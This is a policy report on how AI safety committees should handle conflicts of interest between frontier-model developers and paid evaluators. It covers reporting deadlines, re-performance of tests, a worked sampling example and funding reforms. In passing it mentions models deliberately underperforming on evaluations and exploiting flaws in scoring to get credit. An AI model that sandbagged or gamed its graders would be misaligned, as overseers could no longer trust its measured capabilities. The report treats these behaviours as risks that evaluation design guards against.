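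A contract with the developer gives an evaluator a reason to be lenient, which makes a harsh finding more believable. If the evaluator worked for a rival developer, a harsh finding would deserve more suspicion, but a retest would still be the best way to settle whether the finding is correct.

The assessment should also record when managers first knew about the tie. If they knew when they hired the evaluator and complained only after seeing the result, the committee has good reason to distrust the complaint. The evaluator should be able to reply to the committee directly. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a protected channel through which assessors could report attempted interference, as well as sanctions for companies that retaliate, and a falsely accused evaluator would need both.

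### Keeping small ties from flooding the committee

A committee of part-time directors can't examine every old friendship between a tester and an engineer, so it could handle minor ties on a slower timetable, as Section 405 allows. The committee would also need to know how much the release depends on the evaluation. The assessor can find out by asking whether the developer would still release the model, with the same safeguards, if the evaluation had never happened.

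How a developer should escalate a conflict depends partly on why it wanted an outside evaluation. According to the Frontier Model Forum, outside assessments can confirm a developer's own findings or supply expertise it lacks. A developer whose own team has already run a similar test may be able to do without the outside result. But if it hired the evaluator because it has no specialists in biological weapons, the evaluator's work may be most of the evidence.

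| | The release decision would stand without the work | The release decision depends on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Minor tie, such as a tester who left the developer five years ago and owns no shares | Entry in a quarterly list | Short written summary before the release |
| Serious tie, such as current shares or a large contract | Full report; the developer stops citing the work until the committee decides | Full report; the release waits for the committee's decision |

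Suppose a developer's evaluators employ 100 testers, and each declares two ties a year. If 5 per cent of the 200 ties are serious, the committee gets ten full reports a year. The other 190 go on a quarterly list of about 48 entries, which comes with a few short summaries. The true numbers could be quite different, but the committee's workload depends mainly on the number of serious ties.

Somebody could wrongly put a serious tie on the quarterly list, so the independent assessor should sort the ties without the release team. The committee could also examine five entries at random each quarter and treat several minor ties at the same evaluator as one serious tie.

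### What the committee should receive, and how soon

The evaluation report may not tell the committee about a tie. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what assessments of advanced models increasingly need to disclose, including the system tested, its tools, the resources available and the checks on the results. The evaluator's ties to the developer are not on the list. The committee therefore needs a separate report, which should contain:

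- the nature, value and dates of the tie (Section 405, except for the value);
- the evaluator's own view of the tie's effect, and what it has done or proposes to do about it (Section 405);
- the independent assessor's view, including any disagreement with the evaluator (adapted from the lead auditor's review in Section 405);
- the tasks, grades and conclusions that the conflicted people could have influenced (inference);
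- how the release decision would change without the work (inference);
- who knew about the tie and when, at both the evaluator and the developer (inference);
- the choices open to the committee, with the time, money and access that each would need (inference);
- comments from the evaluator and from the developer's managers, under their own names (inference);
- the test result, in a separate annex (inference).

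The committee would first decide whether the tie is acceptable, then open the annex. Some members may already know the result, but this order still helps those who don't, and it makes it easier to notice if anyone changes their mind after reading the result.

Section 405 sets no deadlines in days. Specific deadlines would be useful here because an AI developer may plan to release a model within days, whereas a financial audit often has weeks to spare. They would also make it harder for managers to delay the report until after the launch. The deadlines below are inferences, but the slower timetable for less significant breaches is based on Section 405.

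| Action | Time limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's notice | One working day after it learns of the tie | Some tests last less than a week |
| Independent assessment | Three working days after the notice | Long enough to read contracts and interview testers, but not to repeat their work |
| Committee's decision | Two working days after the assessment, and before any release that depends on the work | A small committee can meet by video |
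| Re-performance | Ten working days for regrading and limited reruns, or 20 for a full repeat | AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 |
| Public notice | With the release documents, or within ten working days of the decision if the model is already out | Readers of a published result may already be relying on it |
| List of minor ties | Every quarter | No release depends on a quick answer |

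If anyone misses a deadline, the developer should not count the evaluator's work as evidence until the committee has decided. Otherwise managers could keep relying on that work by delaying the decision. In the hypothetical case, the assessor reports on Friday 5 March and the committee meets the following Tuesday, nine days before the planned release.

### The committee's four choices

The committee can accept the work if the tie is small or the evaluator has already dealt with it. For example, a tester with shares might have graded only five tasks, which a colleague without shares has since regraded. The committee should record why it accepted the work, because it may face the same kind of tie again.

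If the tie is more serious but the original records are good, the committee can require some or all of the work to be redone. It can replace the evaluator if it no longer trusts the organisation, for example because the chief executive hid the contract. Finally, it can treat the test as if it had never happened. The developer would then have to rely on other evidence, apply stronger safeguards or wait.

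Under Section 405, a refusal excludes all of the firm's work, but a safety committee could reject the evaluator's grades and keep its raw logs. The logs record what the model did, so they are useful if someone can confirm they are complete.

Few evaluators can replace one another. Even Connecticut, which wants to create a market for them, expects it to be small. Its pilot scheme may approve up to five private verification organisations, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. A replacement with the right skills may also have its own contract with the developer. Each developer should therefore agree terms with a stand-by evaluator in advance and check its ties at the same time.

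When no stand-by evaluator can repeat a test, outsiders may still be able to review it. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could retrain them to become dangerous. Few organisations outside the major developers have the equipment and expertise for such experiments, so OpenAI ran them itself and asked outside assessors to review its methods and results. The assessors' recommendations led to changes in the final tests. A second evaluator could review a conflicted evaluator's work in the same way, though it would depend on someone else's records.

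Re-performance also needs time and access. Charnock and colleagues warn that longer evaluations take up developers' staff time and can interfere with release schedules. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. A full repeat lasting 20 working days, or four weeks, would take up about a quarter of that interval.

The developer can reduce the delay by preparing for it. Charnock and colleagues note that an independent evaluator needs stable access to the same model to replicate a test, even after a newer version comes out. The developer should keep a copy of the tested version and its settings for as long as it relies on the results. The second evaluator should get at least as much access as the first. If the first could read the model's reasoning, a second evaluator who sees only the final answers might miss signs that the model was deliberately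 underperforming. Standard terms and a single contact person would also save time.

If the developer has already released the model, the committee might restrict the capability in question until someone has repeated the test, or withdraw the model if the danger is severe. The developer should meanwhile stop citing the original result.

### What regrading 30 of 120 tasks can find

In the invented case, the committee requires re-performance, starting with the grades. The stand-by evaluator could regrade a random 30 of the 120 tasks. The committee mainly worries that the original evaluator wrongly recorded six or more successes as failures, because six more successes would raise the score from 24 to 30 and trigger the stronger safeguards.

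Suppose there are exactly six wrong grades. Regrading misses them only if all six are among the 90 tasks outside the sample. The chance that the first is there is 90 in 120. If it is, the chance for the second is 89 in 119, because one of the 90 places is taken, and so on. The chance that the sample includes at least one wrong grade is therefore:

1 − (90/120 × 89/119 × 88/118 × 87/117 × 86/116 × 85/115) ≈ 1 − 0.17 = 0.83

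If the true score is 30, the second grader has an 83 per cent chance of finding at least one wrong grade, so the sample will look clean about one time in six. The evaluator would have to regrade 47 tasks to raise the chance of finding one above 95 per cent. These figures assume that the second grader recognises every wrong grade. If she recognises four out of five, her chance of finding at least one in a sample of 30 falls to 74 per cent.

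She can do better by regrading a random 30 of the 96 recorded failures. The training contract gave the original evaluator a reason to record too few successes, so any resulting errors should be among those failures. If all six errors are there, the sample has a 90 per cent chance of including at least one. It would miss errors that made the model look more dangerous than it was, but the committee is not worried about those.

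The recorded failures should include any successes that the evaluator disqualified. A model may get credit for a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and the evaluator has to decide which successes to reject for this reason. According to OpenAI's guidance on outside evaluations, these decisions reduced METR's estimate of the length of task that GPT-5.4 could complete from about 13 hours to about 6. METR may well have been right about every one, but a conflicted evaluator could use the same discretion to make a model look much safer.

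A single wrong grade should lead to a full check of the recorded failures. One wrong grade in 30 suggests about three among the 96 recorded failures, but the true number could easily be higher. At two hours a task, three graders could check all 96 in eight working days, within the ten-day limit.

Even perfect regrading can't show whether the evaluator chose the right tasks. The evaluator might have graded every task correctly but left out the kinds of hacking the model is best at. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators give a clear reason for their choice of tasks and, if they refine a test as they go, record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. With such records, the second evaluator could see whether the first had dropped any tasks after talks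 about the training contract began.

The grading instructions could be faulty too. The Network advises evaluators to use the same scoring criteria when comparing models, and to check automated grades against human judgement on a representative sample. But a second grader who follows faulty instructions will repeat the first grader's errors. If the instructions count a successful attack as a failure because the model took too many steps, both graders will record a failure. Someone therefore has to examine the instructions before regrading starts.

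Regrading also cannot show what the model would have done with more help. Drawing out a model's full abilities, which researchers call elicitation, takes suitable tools, instructions and computing power. OpenAI cites a test by the AI Security Institute in which giving the model ten times as much text to work with improved its performance by up to 59 per cent. In the invented case, a relative gain half that size would raise the score from 24 to about 31, even though the evaluator had graded every task correctly.

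The training contract creates a further risk, much as Scale AI's sale of training data did. A future model may be trained on tasks like those in its own evaluation and so look more capable than it is. In a test of dangerous abilities, this would overstate the danger, which is the safer mistake, but in a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests, it could hide a serious weakness. The evaluator would need to separate its training and testing teams or stop testing for this developer.

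The stand-by evaluator finds one wrong grade in a sample of 30 recorded failures. It checks the other 66 and finds two more, which raises the score to 27. It then reruns the remaining 93 failures with ten times the computing budget, and the model completes another five. The score is now 32, so the developer adds the stronger safeguards and releases the model on 31 March, 13 days late. If the committee had stopped after the regrading, the developer would have released the model without those safeguards.

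Nobody can tell whether the training contract led the first evaluator to use a small budget, since the evaluator might just have wanted to save money. The committee can act on the better evidence without settling that question.

### The record and the public notice

The developer should keep the evaluator's notice, the assessment, the committee's decision and any dissent. A later committee could then treat similar ties alike.

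The public needs less detail. A short notice could name the evaluator, describe the tie and its dates, identify the affected tests and give the committee's decision. In the invented case, it would say that the first evaluator had a contract to build training environments and a second evaluator had raised the score from 24 to 32. A notice from the developer would also cover cases where the evaluator had published its report before it learned of the tie.

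Existing publication rules could let a developer remove the most important part of a conflict notice. Anthropic says it will redact some sensitive information from its published Risk Reports, such as details about its training methods and the organisations it works with. A contract for training environments might reveal both. OpenAI reviews assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy, so it could treat the contract as confidential. The developer should waive its rights to review and redact conflict notices, except where a notice contains a factual error or real technical secrets.

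### Changing who pays

Even if the committee handles the case well, the evaluator still has the $3 million contract that gave rise to the conflict. Because the reporting procedure only limits the damage from a conflict, some researchers would change who chooses and pays evaluators.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund, financed mainly by the leading AI companies. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025, they estimated this at roughly $10 million to $50 million for a top company. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, who would have to rotate so that none stayed with one company too long. The Frontier Model Forum could provide the first money, but an independent nonprofit would run the fund.

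The Gujarat experiment also paid auditors from a central pool, but it assigned them at random and used surprise checks. A fund without those measures might achieve much less. Koivula and Tlaie accept that funding alone is not enough, and also want common professional rules and secure access for assessors.

In the invented case, the fund would have replaced the $200,000 fee and left the $3 million contract in place. The fund could refuse to hire evaluators with contracts like this one, but then it would have fewer to choose from. Even with the fund, testers could still own shares, and the evaluator could still need the developer's permission to test a model. The companies could threaten to stop paying if the fund kept choosing strict assessors, unless a law or a long contract committed them to continue.

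The fund's main advantage in escalating conflicts is that it could do the work of a lead auditor. It would have a reason to ask about the evaluator's ties because it would have chosen the evaluator and would have its own reputation to protect. It could also send another evaluator without waiting for the developer's managers to agree. The developer's safety committee would still have to decide whether to rely on the disputed work, but it would hear about the conflict from an outsider.

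AI Frontiers criticises proposals under which developers would typically choose and pay private organisations to certify them. One such proposal, the FRONTIER Act, reached the US House of Representatives in July 2026 and would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. AI Frontiers would instead make developers buy liability insurance, which would give insurers a financial reason to want strict evaluations. An insurer that expected to pay for a model's damage would want to know if a lenient evaluator had a $3 million contract with the developer.

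A post from the Institute for Law and AI adds that insurers can sometimes have better reasons to invest in safety than their customers do. Making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours. The owner gains nothing from that extra protection, but a company that insures the whole street does. An insurer that covered several AI developers might likewise pay for better tests that all of them could use.

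But an insurer's financial interest in safety ends at its policy limit. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million, but the insurer's expected payment is only $1 million. The insurer might reasonably refuse to spend $2 million on better testing, even if it would halve the risk and save the public far more than it costs. Insurers also compete for customers, and a developer could prefer one that asks fewer questions.

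Insurers may not want the business. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. The insurer Mosaic said people see the technology as too much of a "black box". CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised controls exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' security.

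These two articles are largely about businesses that use AI. An insurer could demand much more information from a developer as a condition of cover. It would then need experts to interpret that information and would probably hire them from the same small group of evaluators, who have the same ties to developers.

A pooled fund therefore looks like the more practical reform for the next few years. A handful of companies could start one by agreement, whereas compulsory insurance needs a law and insurers willing to sell the policies. Either reform would still need a procedure for reporting conflicts, because an evaluator's staff could own shares in the developer or hope for jobs there no matter who paid for the test.
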